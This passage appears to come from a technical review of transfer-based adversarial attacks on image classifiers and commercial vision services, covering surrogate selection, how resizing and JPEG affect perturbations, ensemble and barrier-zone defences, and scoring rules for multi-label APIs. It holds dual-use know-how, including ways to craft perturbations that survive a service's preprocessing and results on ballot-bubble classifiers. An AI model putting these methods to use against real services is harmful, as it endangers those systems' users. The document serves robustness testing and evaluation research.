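On CIFAR-100, attack success had a correlation of 0.81 with shared pictures and −0.31 with shared classes. A correlation near 1 means that success rises steadily with the overlap, and a negative one means that it tends to fall. On Mini-ImageNet, which has 100 classes of somewhat larger pictures, the correlations were 0.82 for shared pictures and 0.22 for shared classes. On the two 10-class datasets, shared classes had the stronger correlation. Fashion-MNIST, which contains pictures of clothing, had correlations of 0.32 for pictures and 0.82 for classes. On CIFAR-10 they were −0.43 and 0.66, so attacks tended to work less well when the models shared more pictures. Richards and colleagues have no explanation for the unexpected signs.

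These correlations measure how regular a trend is, not how many percentage points it adds to the success rate. They also vary too much between datasets to correct a transfer rate measured on a public model zoo for a service whose training data is unknown.

The five runs disagreed most when the models had few classes in common. The scoring may explain part of this, since with two common classes the result depends entirely on which two the random draw picked. The variation still matters to a tester who guesses a service's classes and trains a single surrogate on them, because another equally reasonable guess could give a very different rate.

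Richards and colleagues propose a masked attack to reduce this uncertainty. At each step of PGD, the attack hides a random selection of the surrogate's class scores and computes a change to the picture. It does this for 100 different selections and averages the changes, so it cannot depend on one neighbouring class that the target may lack. On CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, this removed nearly all of the variation due to shared classes. They suggest estimating a lower bound on an attacker's success by running the attack with a surrogate that shares few classes and no pictures with the target.

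For a service, that estimate would be a rough guide, not a guaranteed minimum. The surrogate and target in the experiments always had the same architecture, and the perturbation budget was 0.3, as in the early attacks on Amazon's and Google's platforms. The researchers had the resources for only single runs on full ImageNet, with at most 100 common classes.

### How an attack crosses between label sets

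The feature attack holds up better than MI-FGSM because it targets the output of an intermediate layer of the network. This output, called a feature map, records where patterns such as scales or wheels appear in the picture. The last layers convert these patterns into scores for one particular list of classes. Networks with different class lists can still respond to the same patterns, so a change that adds scale-like texture to one network's feature map may do the same in another.

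The attack has two stages. For each chosen layer $\ell$ and each class, the attacker first trains a small classifier to estimate the probability that a feature map came from a picture of that class. The attacker then looks for a change $\delta$ to the picture, within the perturbation budget, that maximizes

$$\sum_{\ell}\lambda_\ell\left[p\big(c\mid f_\ell(x+\delta)\big)+\eta\,\frac{\|f_\ell(x+\delta)-f_\ell(x)\|_2}{\|f_\ell(x)\|_2}\right]$$

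Here $f_\ell(x)$ is the surrogate's feature map for picture $x$, and $c$ is the class the attacker wants to imitate. The first term makes the feature map resemble that class, and the second pushes it away from the original. The weights $\lambda_\ell$ and $\eta$ balance the layers and the two terms. The version in the table also lowers the usual loss on the surrogate's final scores.

Inkawhich and colleagues (2020) checked this explanation by measuring how strongly each layer responded to the chosen class. Targeted MI-FGSM changed the responses of the surrogate's last few layers but had very little effect in the target. The feature attack changed the responses of intermediate layers in both models. It also raised targeted success from 3.0% to 57.9% when transferring from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, both ordinary ImageNet models, so its advantage does not depend on the surrogate and target having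 different training data.

If attacks transfer through patterns that the surrogate and target share, they might work even when the two models have no labels in common. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer ...?* An attacker who wants the target to answer "snake" needs a proxy class if the surrogate has no "snake" label. To find one, the researchers sent clean pictures from the surrogate's classes to the target and recorded its answers. If the target often labelled lizards as snakes, they altered the attack picture so that the surrogate saw it as similar to a lizard. This search for proxies means the attack is not strictly query-free, although the researchers point out that an attacker could guess many of these pairs of classes.

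One experiment divided 30 broad ImageNet classes between surrogates and targets in two ways. In the easier division, both sides had some dogs, cats and vehicles, but never the same ones. In the harder one, the surrogates had all the dogs and the targets had all the cats and road vehicles. Each attack imitated a surrogate class to make the target model predict one of its own classes. Averaged over six target architectures, the best pairs of classes in the easier test reached 69.2% targeted success (imitating spaniels to produce a different dog class) and 65.3% (imitating small vehicles to produce large ones). The best pair in the harder test reached 44.8% (imitating trains to produce large vehicles).

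Some pairs with a strong match on clean pictures failed almost completely. Imitating boats made the target model answer "large vehicle" only 2.1% of the time, though 59.9% of those pictures received some wrong label. Success also depended on the starting picture. The lizard attack produced "snake" for 84% of monkey pictures but only 32% of clothing pictures. A single average can therefore hide large differences between the cases a service owner cares about.

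The researchers also attacked models trained on Places365, a collection of scenes in 365 classes, using surrogates trained on ImageNet. The feature attack caused errors on 76% to 95% of pictures, depending on the pair of classes. These rates may be so high because the Places365 models are easy to disturb. Even targeted MI-FGSM caused errors on 53% to 64% of pictures, about twice its rate in the other two tests. A noise baseline would help to settle this. The targeted results ranged from 6.6% to 80.8% across 20 pairs that the researchers picked because they looked promising, so a randomly chosen label would probably do worse.

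More recent work gives a less favourable picture of targeted attacks. Gonçalves, Miyazaki and Omachi (2025), in *Breaking Dataset Boundaries*, note that several earlier attacks described as "cross-domain" had used a surrogate trained on the target's own dataset. They built an attack without this leak, in which the attacker supplies an example image of the wanted class and a generator imitates that image's intermediate features. They trained the generator on 200 ImageNet classes with a perturbation budget of 16/255.

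With DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, this attack had 44.1% targeted success on an ImageNet ResNet-50, for classes the generator had not seen in training. On ResNet-50 models trained to distinguish bird species, aircraft and cars, success fell to 12.8%, 16.3% and 12.4%. These rates are still far above chance, which is about 0.5% for 200 bird species. On STL-10, which has only 10 classes, success never exceeded 6.7%, which is below the 10% expected by chance.

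Gonçalves and colleagues also compared layers of a ResNet-50 surrogate, using ImageNet classes new to the generator, and found that intermediate layers worked best. They suggest that early layers have not yet picked out useful features and that late layers are too specific to the surrogate's own dataset and classes.

### Using several surrogates

Mao and colleagues found no architecture that was always the best surrogate against deployed services, which is a reason to try several. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, give the most detailed evidence on how to choose them. They trained 60 fake-face detectors, one for each combination of six network designs, two kinds of pretraining (on ImageNet or on face recognition) and five sets of fakes. They then used each detector as a surrogate to attack every other one, with a perturbation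 budget of 8/255, and counted only fakes the target had detected before the attack.

They used AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, and CW-EOT, which averages over small rotations, shifts and noise while crafting. For each property, they compared pairs of detectors that shared it with otherwise similar pairs that did not. The table shows how many percentage points of success each shared property was associated with:

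| Shared by surrogate and target | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact network design | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Set of fakes used in training | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Broad type only (convolutional or transformer) | 3.7 | 7.1 |

These effects are large relative to the average success rates, which were only 7.2% for AutoAttack and 19.5% for CW-EOT. The benefit of matching the target's training data also depends heavily on the attack, so no single correction for unknown data could work for every published rate. The pretraining result matters for any service built on a public backbone, because the service may share its pretraining with a surrogate that the tester takes from a model zoo.

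A low rate from one surrogate is weak evidence that a target is robust. Mamede and colleagues also counted how often at least one suitable surrogate fooled the target, excluding those that shared the target's network design or its complete set of fakes. This raised average success to 64.5%. But each target had 30 or 40 remaining surrogates with two attacks each, so the attacker could try 60 or 80 versions of every picture. The figure is therefore comparable to a success rate after 60 or 80 submissions, $S(60)$ or $S(80)$, not to a transfer rate from one submission. The results also come from detectors that only choose between "real" and "fake", with one training run for each combination.

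An attacker who can submit only one image can instead craft it on several surrogates. Wang and colleagues used ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3. Their basic ensemble attack fooled ViT 32.2% of the time and Swin 65.3%, well above the rates for I-FGSM or MI-FGSM using ResNet-50 alone. Their reported average success rate of 66.8% includes the four surrogates, which the attack fooled almost every time. The average over the other nine targets is 52.2%. All of these models were trained on ImageNet, so the results show that the attack transfers to new architectures, but not whether it transfers to models trained on other data.

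Readers should also check which data differ in a "cross-dataset" test. In the one in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, the surrogates and targets were all trained on the same face dataset, and only the attacked images came from another. PGD's success between different detectors fell from 89.8% to 66.7% in this test, and the paper concludes that attackers do not need access to the defender's data distribution. But the attacker still had the main advantage, a surrogate trained on the same dataset as the target. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) likewise found that, for models that link images and text, the choice of surrogates affects transfer much more than the images used to craft the attack.

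### What each choice lets a tester conclude

Testing with a surrogate and a public target model trained on the same data can show whether an attack transfers between architectures. The resulting rate usually overestimates success against a service trained on different data, but it is not a strict upper limit, because in a few of these experiments attacks succeeded more often when the training data overlapped less.

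A target trained on different pictures can show how much the attack depends on shared data. The tester crafts the adversarial examples on a public ImageNet surrogate, then sends them to two targets with the same architecture, classes and number of training pictures. One target shares the surrogate's data and gives the zoo rate $Z$. The other has learned from different pictures and gives a second rate, $Z'$. With the service success rate $S$, the deployment gap splits into two parts:

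$$D = Z - S = (Z - Z') + (Z' - S)$$

For the holiday-photo service, the zoo rate was 80% and attacker A's success rate was 30%. If the rate on the second target is 65%, about 15 points of the 50-point drop probably come from the change of training data, and the other 35 from everything else, such as the service's labels, preprocessing or defences. The clean filter has to cover both targets as well as the service. The split is an estimate, because the tester's second dataset may differ from ImageNet more or less than the vendor's private photographs do.

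Using surrogates with several architectures helps testers avoid a different mistake, calling a service robust because one poorly matched surrogate failed. If adversarial images made with any of the surrogates fool the service, an attacker does not need the service's training data. To report a transfer rate, though, the tester has to choose the surrogate or ensemble before seeing the service's answers. A tester who tries ten surrogates and reports the best result for each photograph has measured $S(10)$ instead.

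## Allowing for preprocessing and combined models

For the holiday-photo service, the change of training data left 35 of the 50 points in the deployment gap unexplained. Some of that loss may occur before the picture reaches a model or after the model scores it. A service decodes the uploaded file and may recompress it. It then resizes the picture to its model's input size, often crops it to a square, runs one or more models, and drops labels whose scores fall below a threshold.

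Transfer experiments often skip these steps. Li and colleagues found that many papers fed adversarial examples straight into the target model or only resized them to fit.

### What each step does to a perturbation

An attack calculates changes in fractions of a colour level, but ordinary image files decode to whole levels from 0 to 255. Rounding to whole levels moves a value by at most half a level, so it barely affects a perturbation of 16 levels, but coarser rounding can matter. If a service keeps only 16 of the 256 levels, evenly spaced, neighbouring levels are 17 apart. A change of 8 then either disappears or becomes a jump of 17, depending on the original value.

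JPEG compression divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of smooth and fine wave patterns. It then rounds the strength of each pattern, most coarsely for fine patterns, which people barely notice. This rounding may therefore erase a perturbation made of faint, fine detail, especially at low quality settings.

Resizing can also remove fine detail. Suppose a service halves a picture's width and height by averaging each block of 2 by 2 pixels, and a perturbation changes every pixel by plus or minus 8/255. If the signs alternate like the squares of a checkerboard, each block contains two of each. If the pattern is smooth, with the same sign across a large patch, nearly every block contains four of one kind. In colour levels, the block averages are:

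$$\frac{8-8-8+8}{4}=0 \qquad\qquad \frac{8+8+8+8}{4}=8$$

The checkerboard disappears and the smooth pattern keeps its full strength, although both use the same budget. A pattern of random signs falls in between, with a typical block average of 4 levels. Stripes two pixels wide remain if their edges line up with the blocks, but disappear if the picture shifts sideways by one pixel.

Other resizing methods give different results. Nearest-neighbour resizing keeps only one pixel from each block. If it always keeps the top-left pixel, the checkerboard turns into a uniform change in brightness of 8 levels. An attacker who knows the resizing method can also alter a large picture so that it shrinks into a different one. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* combined this technique with an attack on the model and found that most defences against scaling attacks failed against the combination.

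Cropping deletes whatever the attacker changed near the border. A crop from 256 to 224 pixels a side removes 23% of the picture. Under an L-infinity budget, the changes in the centre keep their full strength.

### What unknown preprocessing does to query attacks

*Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* (Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini, 2022) measured how much an attacker loses by ignoring these preprocessing steps. The attacks it tested use no surrogate. They query the target repeatedly, see only its top label, and gradually shrink a perturbation that already works. The paper therefore reports the size of the final perturbation instead of a success rate. Size is measured by the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and a weaker attack ends with a larger perturbation.

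Against a ResNet-18 without preprocessing, the HopSkipJump attack produced perturbations with an average norm of 3.6. When the target first shrank the image from 1,024 to 224 pixels a side, the norm rose to 16.5 with nearest-neighbour resizing and 25.5 with bilinear resizing, which blends nearby pixels. From results like the bilinear one, the paper concludes that a single preprocessing step can make attacks up to seven times less effective.

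Dividing a transfer rate by seven would be a mistake. Even the change to each pixel grew by much less than sevenfold. The larger picture has about 21 times as many pixels, so the same change per pixel gives a norm about 4.6 times as large. The three norms correspond to root-mean-square changes of about 2.4, 2.4 and 3.7 levels per colour value. Most of the sevenfold loss would probably disappear under the L-infinity budgets used in transfer experiments.

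JPEG compression hindered the attack more than rounding to 8 bits did. The root-mean-square change in a targeted attack was about 13 levels on the bare model, 18 when the target resized, cropped and rounded a large picture to 8 bits, and 41 when JPEG at quality 60 replaced the rounding.

An attacker who knows the preprocessing can avoid much of this loss. For resizing, Sitawarin and colleagues shrink the picture first and attack the small version. They then calculate the smallest change to the original that will shrink to the same result:

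$$\delta = M^{+}\big(x_m^{adv}-x_m\big)$$

Here $x_m$ is the small clean image and $x_m^{adv}$ is its adversarial version. The matrix $M$ resizes the original image, and its pseudo-inverse $M^{+}$ gives the smallest change to the original that produces $x_m^{adv}$ after resizing. With nearest-neighbour resizing, this reduced the norm of the change from 16.5 to 3.7, almost the same as for the model without preprocessing.

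Sitawarin and colleagues also worked out the preprocessing of public models on the hosting site Hugging Face by sending them test images. This took about 50 queries when the model used a common input size, and about 630 when any size from 200 to 800 pixels was possible.

The sevenfold figure and the method for identifying preprocessing apply only to attackers who query the target, which transfer attackers don't do. The same is true of the paper's main explanation for the loss, which is that many queries differ only in details that the preprocessing removes, so the attacker learns nothing from them. Cropping and resizing still remove the same parts of a perturbation however the attacker made it. The formula for $\delta$ also works for an image crafted on a surrogate, if the attacker guesses the resizing method correctly.

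### Measurements on transfer attacks

Li and colleagues found that ordinary resizing and cropping had only a small effect. They crafted I-FGSM images on ResNet-50 with a budget of 8/255 and sent them to the targets with and without each target's usual preprocessing. The preprocessing raised the targets' average accuracy on these images from 86.16% to 87.79%.

The effect may be small because the pictures were already close to the models' input size. The usual pipeline for ResNet-50, for example, resizes to 256 pixels and crops to 224. This result is weak evidence about a service that shrinks a large photograph or compresses it heavily. A tester can avoid most of the shrinking by uploading small pictures, and should report the upload size either way.

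Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, isolated the effect of JPEG. Their target was always the same ResNet-50, with different *purifiers* in front of it. A purifier is a step meant to remove perturbations before classification. The attacker had the same ResNet-50, either bare or with a purifier of the attacker's own choice in front. The budget was only 4/255. The table shows the percentage of pictures that each target got wrong:

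| How the attacker crafted the image | No purifier | Mean filter (5 by 5 pixels) | JPEG, quality 20 | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.0 | 13.0 | 10.6 | 4.8 |
| PGD on the bare ResNet-50 | 100.0 | 31.4 | 19.4 | 6.0 |
| PGD through a mean filter | 51.4 | 100.0 | 35.8 | 7.4 |
| PGD through DDIM | 87.6 | 94.2 | 82.2 | 63.6 |

DiffPure and DDIM are diffusion purifiers, which add noise to a picture and then use a generative model to remove the noise and, ideally, the perturbation with it.

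JPEG compression alone, at quality 20, cuts the success of plain PGD from 100% to 19.4%. But that setting is harsh, and the compressed pipeline also misclassifies 10.6% of clean pictures. If those errors persist under attack, PGD fools only about 10% of the pictures that the pipeline would otherwise classify correctly.

The last row shows that the result depends heavily on the attack. Images crafted through DDIM fool the JPEG pipeline 82.2% of the time, although the attacker never used JPEG. The rate is 99.6% with a budget of 8/255 and 100% with 16/255. No single correction for JPEG can therefore work for every published transfer rate. These figures are also poor predictors of success against a deployed service, because the attacker and the target used the same classifier.

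Choosing the wrong purifier can make an attack less successful. Images crafted through a mean filter always succeed against that filter, but they fool an unfiltered ResNet-50 only about half the time.

Extra processing steps can make an attack weaker or stronger. In *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems*, Acharya, Barnett and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers that decide whether a bubble on a ballot is blank or filled. They printed the altered bubbles, scanned them and used another network to remove the scanning noise. Against the Square Attack, a query attack, the CaiT transformer's accuracy rose from 50.0% on digital images to 89.6% on scanned ones. But one transfer attack became stronger, and a ResNet's accuracy fell from 93.8% on digital images to 60.4% on scanned ones. The researchers had retrained the surrogate on scanned images for that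 test, which may explain why printing and scanning seemed to help the attack.

### When a service combines several models

A service can average the scores of several models, take a majority vote, or pick one model at random for each request. If it picks at random, an attack's success rate is the average of its success rates against each model. The success rate against a majority vote also depends on whether the models make the same mistakes.

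Take a task with two possible answers and three models, each of which an adversarial image fools with probability $p$. If the errors are independent, the probability that at least two models are wrong is

$$P = 3p^2(1-p)+p^3$$

The first term covers the three ways in which exactly two models can be wrong, and the second covers the case where all three are. At the other extreme, the errors are fully correlated, so each image fools either all three models or none, and the vote changes nothing:

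| Fooling rate of each model | Majority vote, independent errors | Majority vote, fully correlated errors | Unanimous vote, independent errors | Unanimous vote, fully correlated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.648 | 0.6 | 0.216 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.216 | 0.3 | 0.027 | 0.3 |

Combining models therefore doesn't always make an attack less successful. If the models' errors are independent, a majority vote lowers the attack's success rate when it fools each model less than half the time and raises it when it fools each model more than half the time. Real models' errors fall between independent and fully correlated. If errors are fully correlated on half of the images and independent on the rest, a majority vote of three models reduces a fooling rate of 0.3 to 0.258. With more than two labels, the fooled models may also choose different wrong answers, which splits their votes and helps the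 defender.

Strong transfer attacks are designed to find images that fool many models at once, so they are likely to produce correlated errors. Voting among models may therefore protect a service well against an old attack but poorly against a newer one.

The unanimous-vote columns describe a service that gives an answer only when all its models agree. An attack can never succeed against such a service more often than it does against its most resistant model.

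### Rejecting pictures when models disagree

Mahmood, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) built a defence on this principle in *Besting the Black-Box*. They call the regions where the models disagree *barrier zones*, and flag any picture that falls in one as adversarial. To make the models' errors less alike, they gave each model its own secret transformation, which scales pictures to a particular size and applies a fixed random change to their pixel values. They trained each model on pictures altered by its own transformation.

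They tested up to eight models on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, using surrogates trained on the same data as the defence. The strongest transfer attack fooled the eight-model version on 7.2% of the CIFAR-10 pictures and 9.4% of the Fashion-MNIST pictures that it had classified correctly before the attack.

The models also give conflicting labels to ordinary pictures, which lowers the defence's accuracy when there is no attack. On Fashion-MNIST, a single undefended model labelled 93.56% of clean pictures correctly, but the eight-model defence labelled only 77.79% correctly. Under the strongest transfer attack, the defence avoided a wrong label on about 70 of every 78 pictures that it labelled correctly without an attack.

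Simpler defences did much worse. Mahmood and colleagues tested a combination of a VGG16 and a ResNet56, and an ensemble trained to make its members differ. Both kept high clean accuracy but gave little protection. According to the researchers, this is because an image that fools one ordinary model will probably fool the others into giving the same wrong label, which is close to the fully correlated case. A confidence threshold on a single model did not help much either. Query attacks got past a 70% threshold every time.

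The good results for barrier zones may not hold against current attacks. The transfer tests used six standard attacks, each run on a single undefended surrogate and none built to survive image transformations. The DDIM results suggest that an attacker who prepares for one kind of preprocessing can beat several others. A unanimous vote gives little protection if the same image fools every model.

Acharya and colleagues chose the models for their barrier zone by measuring transfer between candidates. They crafted images against each of eight ballot classifiers, printed and scanned them, and tested them on the other seven. Transfer was very uneven. CaiT misclassified 40.8% of the images crafted against a simple linear model, while VGG16 misclassified at most 0.2% of those crafted against any other model.

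Another model misread exactly 50.0% of the images from all seven sources. Half of the test images showed blank bubbles and half showed filled ones, so a model that always gave the same answer would have the same error rate. The figure may therefore reflect a fault in the test rather than transfer.

Acharya and colleagues built a two-model barrier zone from CaiT and a ResNet20 that uses spiking neurons. CaiT had misread 4.6% of the images crafted against the ResNet20, and the ResNet20 had misread 0.8% of those crafted against CaiT. In the digital tests, a query attack called ADBA failed every time against eight versions of this kind of defence, which combined two to six models. The ADBA result is evidence about query attacks and does not give a transfer rate for the combined system.

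They also report 100% clean accuracy for the pair, but this figure probably leaves out the pictures that the pair rejected. The two models scored 99.61% and 99.29% separately on the same validation set, and a unanimous vote cannot be right more often than the less accurate model. Rejection should still lower clean accuracy much less here than on Fashion-MNIST, because models that are almost always right rarely disagree.

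### Changing one component at a time

A tester who sees only the final success rate cannot tell which part of a service weakened the attack. Wang, Zheng and colleagues could attribute the drop in success to JPEG because they kept the classifier fixed and changed only the purifier. They studied adversarial training the same way. PGD images crafted on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled that model every time, but fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 only 0.4% of the time. Matching a service's architecture may therefore help an attacker very little if the vendor used a different training method.

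They also tested systems that answer questions about pictures, keeping the same language model and changing only the image encoder, the network that processes the picture. Images crafted with CLIP, an ordinary encoder, never fooled the system that used SimCLIP, an adversarially trained one. Images crafted with FARE, which is also adversarially trained, fooled it 11.6% of the time.

A rate of 11.6% looks low, but even an attacker with full access to the SimCLIP system succeeded only 12.8% of the time. Wang, Zheng and colleagues therefore divide the transfer rate by the rate with full access:

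$$\frac{11.6}{12.8}\approx 0.91$$

A ratio near 1 means that transfer lost almost nothing, and the rate is low because the target is hard to fool. The ratio for CLIP is 0, so the surrogate was a poor match. Only the vendor can calculate this ratio for a commercial service, but a tester can do so for a local copy.

For the holiday-photo service, the tester could start with the local target trained on different pictures, which the attack fooled 65% of the time, and add likely preprocessing steps. Suppose the results are:

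| Target | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Local model, no preprocessing | 65% |
| Local model with resizing | 55% |
| Local model with JPEG | 45% |
| Local model with resizing and JPEG | 43% |
| The service | 30% |

Resizing and JPEG compression together account for 22 of the 35 unexplained points. The other 13 may come from the service's labels, thresholds, extra models or defences, or from preprocessing that the tester guessed wrongly. The split of the 22 points depends on which step the tester adds first. JPEG accounts for 20 points if added first but only 12 if added after resizing, because both steps remove some of the same fine detail. The tester should report the results for both orders.

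Since the service's real settings are unknown, the tester should also repeat the test with several input sizes and JPEG qualities and report the range of results. The tester has to apply the clean filter to every version of the local pipeline. Pictures with random noise should go through the same steps, because preprocessing can change the noise baseline too.

A tester who wants to find the source of a loss in attack success should also choose a perturbation budget at which the attack sometimes fails. In tests by Wang, Zheng and colleagues, images crafted through DDIM at 16/255 fooled the ResNet-50 every time behind all eight purifiers, so testing only at that budget would have shown no difference between the purifiers. At 4/255, the success rates ranged from 58.0% to 96.2%. The tester should then measure the deployment gap separately, at the budget of the published claim.

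## Scoring a service that uses different labels

Preprocessing did not explain 13 points of the holiday-photo service's deployment gap. Some of those points may come from how the tester decides which answers are wrong.

An ImageNet model gives a single answer that is either the true class or an error, but a commercial service can return several correct labels for one image. When Mao and colleagues sent a photograph of a baseball to AWS Rekognition, Amazon's image-labelling service, it returned "sports" with 91.7% confidence, "sphere" with 86.7% and "baseball" with 78.9%. All three labels are correct, but comparing only the top label with "baseball" would record an error. For a picture of the digit zero, the service returned "text", "number" and "symbol", but not "zero".

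A tester can't simply match one set of labels to the other. According to *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, no full list of Google Cloud Vision's labels is available, and the number of labels it returns varies by image. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) puts Baidu's vocabulary at more than 100,000 categories.

### Label mappings and confidence thresholds

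Mao and colleagues worked out a scoring method for four services: Google Cloud Vision, AWS Rekognition, Alibaba's Aliyun and Baidu Cloud. They used ten ImageNet classes with 20 photographs each, and scored the answers as follows:

1. Send the unaltered photographs of a class to the service and read all the labels it returns.
2. Select by hand the labels that fit the class. These form the label mapping $M_c$ for class $c$ on that service.
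3. Choose a confidence threshold $\sigma$ for the service. It should discard as many low-confidence labels as possible without much loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures.
4. Send the adversarial examples, drop the labels at or below the threshold, and compare the rest with the mapping.

The threshold was 50% for AWS and Google, which gave most labels high scores, and 10% for Alibaba and Baidu, which gave many labels low scores. Using 50% for all four would probably have discarded many correct answers from Alibaba and Baidu and made both look easier to fool.

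If $P$ is the service's response, a set of labels $l$ with scores $s$, then

$$c \text{ matches } P \iff \text{some } (l,s)\in P \text{ has } l\in M_c \text{ and } s>\sigma$$

The *misclassification rate* is the share of adversarial examples for which the service's response no longer matches the original class. The *matching rate* is the share for which the response matches the surrogate's wrong answer. Mao and colleagues calculate both rates for every attack, including untargeted ones.

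The service returns a list of labels, so an image can count as misclassified, matched, or both. Suppose the surrogate classifies an altered image of a baseball as a golf ball. If the service returns "golf ball" without "baseball", the image counts as misclassified and matched. If it returns both labels, the image is only matched, and if it returns just "cloud", the image is only misclassified. The matching rate can therefore exceed the misclassification rate, as it did on Alibaba's service. This can't happen with a model that returns a single label.

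Both rates divide by all the adversarial examples sent, so the misclassification rate still requires the clean filter, applied here with the label mapping. The matching rate instead requires checking that the wrong class was absent from the clean response. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* notes that "dog", the target label in an attack on a skiing photograph, did not appear before the attack.

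### Mappings that are too narrow or too wide

A mapping is too narrow if it leaves out acceptable labels. If the mapping for baseball lacks "ball game", a response of "ball game" counts as an error, which inflates the misclassification rate. When baseball is the attacker's target class, the same response wrongly counts as a failure, which lowers the matching rate. A mapping that is too wide makes the misclassification rate too low and the matching rate too high.

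Mao and colleagues found that some of their mappings were too wide, including one that counted "sports" as a match for baseball. They argue that this does little harm, because most misclassification rates were still substantial and all the matching rates were small. The argument holds for the misclassification rate, which wide mappings can only lower. It is weaker for the matching rate, which wide mappings would have raised, because they also use that rate to conclude that targeted attacks can succeed on real services.

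A mapping can also be too wide and too narrow at once, and then the direction of the bias is unknown. This can happen because step 2 collects labels only from responses to clean photographs, so the mapping omits any acceptable label that first appears after the attack.

Raising the threshold has the same effect as narrowing the mapping. If the score for "baseball" falls from 52% to 48%, the attack succeeds at a 50% threshold, even if "baseball" is still the service's top label. Mao and colleagues advise against reusing their thresholds for other classes. They also point out that the choice of threshold affects comparisons between services, but not their conclusions about attacks and surrogates.

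*Enhancing Targeted Attack Transferability via Diversified Weight Pruning* (2022) reports that Google returns only labels with more than 50% confidence, so the 50% threshold may not have removed any of Google's labels.

### The rules in attack papers

Many published success rates against commercial services come from short demonstrations in papers that propose a new attack. These papers usually test one service, and their scoring rules differ.

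Liang and Xiao (2023), in *StyLess*, count a success when Google's top label changes. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation*, count one when the attacker's chosen class appears anywhere among ten returned labels. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective*, use the same rule for targeted attacks, and for untargeted attacks require the true class to be missing from the whole list. All three crafted their images on ResNet-50:

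| Test on Google | Images | Success means | Earlier attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and Xiao | 1,000 | top label changed | 75.6% | 85.2% |
| Qin and colleagues | 500 | chosen class in the list | 46.4% (232 images) | 68.4% (342 images) |
| Zhu and colleagues, untargeted | 500 | true class not in the list | 51.8% | 86.6% |
| Zhu and colleagues, targeted | 500 | chosen class in the list | 19.4% | 48.6% |

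The rule in the first row needs no label mapping, because it compares the service's answer with its earlier one. But it doesn't take into account whether either answer is right. For a baseball photograph, a change from "sports" to "ball" counts as a success, even though losing "baseball" from third place does not.

The deployment gap is hard to interpret because the public model Inception-v3 and Google's service were scored by different rules. The two attacks that Liang and Xiao compare reached 96.2% and 99.2% on Inception-v3, which is 20.6 and 14.0 points higher than on Google. Those gaps could be larger or smaller under a common rule. The new attack led by only 3.0 points on Inception-v3, compared with 9.6 on Google, perhaps because nearly every image already fooled Inception-v3.

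A targeted attack on Google counts as a success if the chosen class appears anywhere in the list of up to ten labels, while an attack on a public model succeeds only if the model ranks that class first. The best attack in Qin and colleagues had 64.1% targeted success on Inception-v3 and 68.4% on Google. The 4.3-point higher rate on Google does not necessarily mean that Google is easier to attack, because Qin and colleagues searched the whole list there and also treated classes with similar meanings as the same. A fairer comparison would search Inception-v3's top ten classes and merge the same classes there.

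The results of Zhu and colleagues suggest that a lenient scoring rule can count successes that the attack did not cause. Targeted PGD images succeeded at most 2.8% of the time on any public model other than the surrogate, but 8.2% of the time on Google. Their new attack did better on Inception-v3 (75.9%) than on Google (48.6%). With Inception-v3 as the zoo target, the gap is −7.6 points for PGD and 27.3 points for the new attack. Some of the PGD successes may be labels that Google would have returned anyway, and its responses to the clean images could show whether they are.

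A service can still be hard to attack under a lenient scoring rule. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) also counts an attack as successful if the chosen class appears anywhere in the list of labels Google returns, and it still found Google much harder to fool than the public models it tested.

When classes are matched by hand, the success rate can also vary with how broad the accepted labels are. *Enhancing Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples* (2024) reuses a test from an earlier attack on Google, with five target classes and a short list of accepted labels for each. The earlier attack's success rate originally ranged from 23% for "parachute" to 61% for "bulldog". Only the label "parachute" counted for the first, but "dog" and "companion dog" counted for the second. About one in nine photographs in a random ImageNet sample would show a dog, and unless the testers removed these, they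 could count as successful "bulldog" attacks without being changed.

Some rules are stricter than ImageNet scoring. The query attack in *Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack* (2020) tries to remove all three of Google's original top labels. In the paper's example, those labels all relate to a panda, so removing them means Google no longer recognizes the animal. For the baseball photograph, the same rule would require removing "sports" and "sphere" as well, although both are still true.

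Zhang and colleagues report two untargeted success rates on Baidu. "Not Max" requires the top label to be wrong, and "Not Top5" requires all of the first five to be wrong. The difference between the rates is the share of images for which the top label was wrong but a correct label remained in the first five. Both rates depend on what counts as wrong. For an altered picture of snails, the researchers describe "insects" as a class close to "snails", though a zoologist would count that label as wrong.

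### One response under every rule

Suppose a service labels a clean baseball photograph "sports" (92%), "ball" (87%) and "baseball" (79%). An attacker alters the photograph to make it look like a golf ball, and the service now returns:

"ball" (83%), "sports" (76%), "golf ball" (64%), "grass" (58%), "plant" (55%), "baseball" (38%)

The narrow mappings below accept only "baseball" for a baseball and "golf ball" for a golf ball. The wide mappings also accept "ball" and "sports" for both.

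| Rule for a successful attack | Narrow mappings | Wide mappings |
|---|---|---|
| Top label changed | yes | yes |
| Original top three labels all gone | no | no |
| Top label wrong | yes | no |
| First five labels all wrong | yes | no |
| True class not in the list | no | no |
| Misclassified, 50% threshold | yes | no |
| Misclassified, 10% threshold | no | no |
| Chosen class in the list | yes | yes |
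| Matched, 50% or 10% threshold | yes | yes |
| Chosen class in first place | no | yes |

With the narrow mappings and a 50% threshold, this image counts under both rates that Mao and colleagues use. At a 10% threshold, it counts only as matched. The wide mappings make the targeted results meaningless, because the clean photograph would also match "golf ball".

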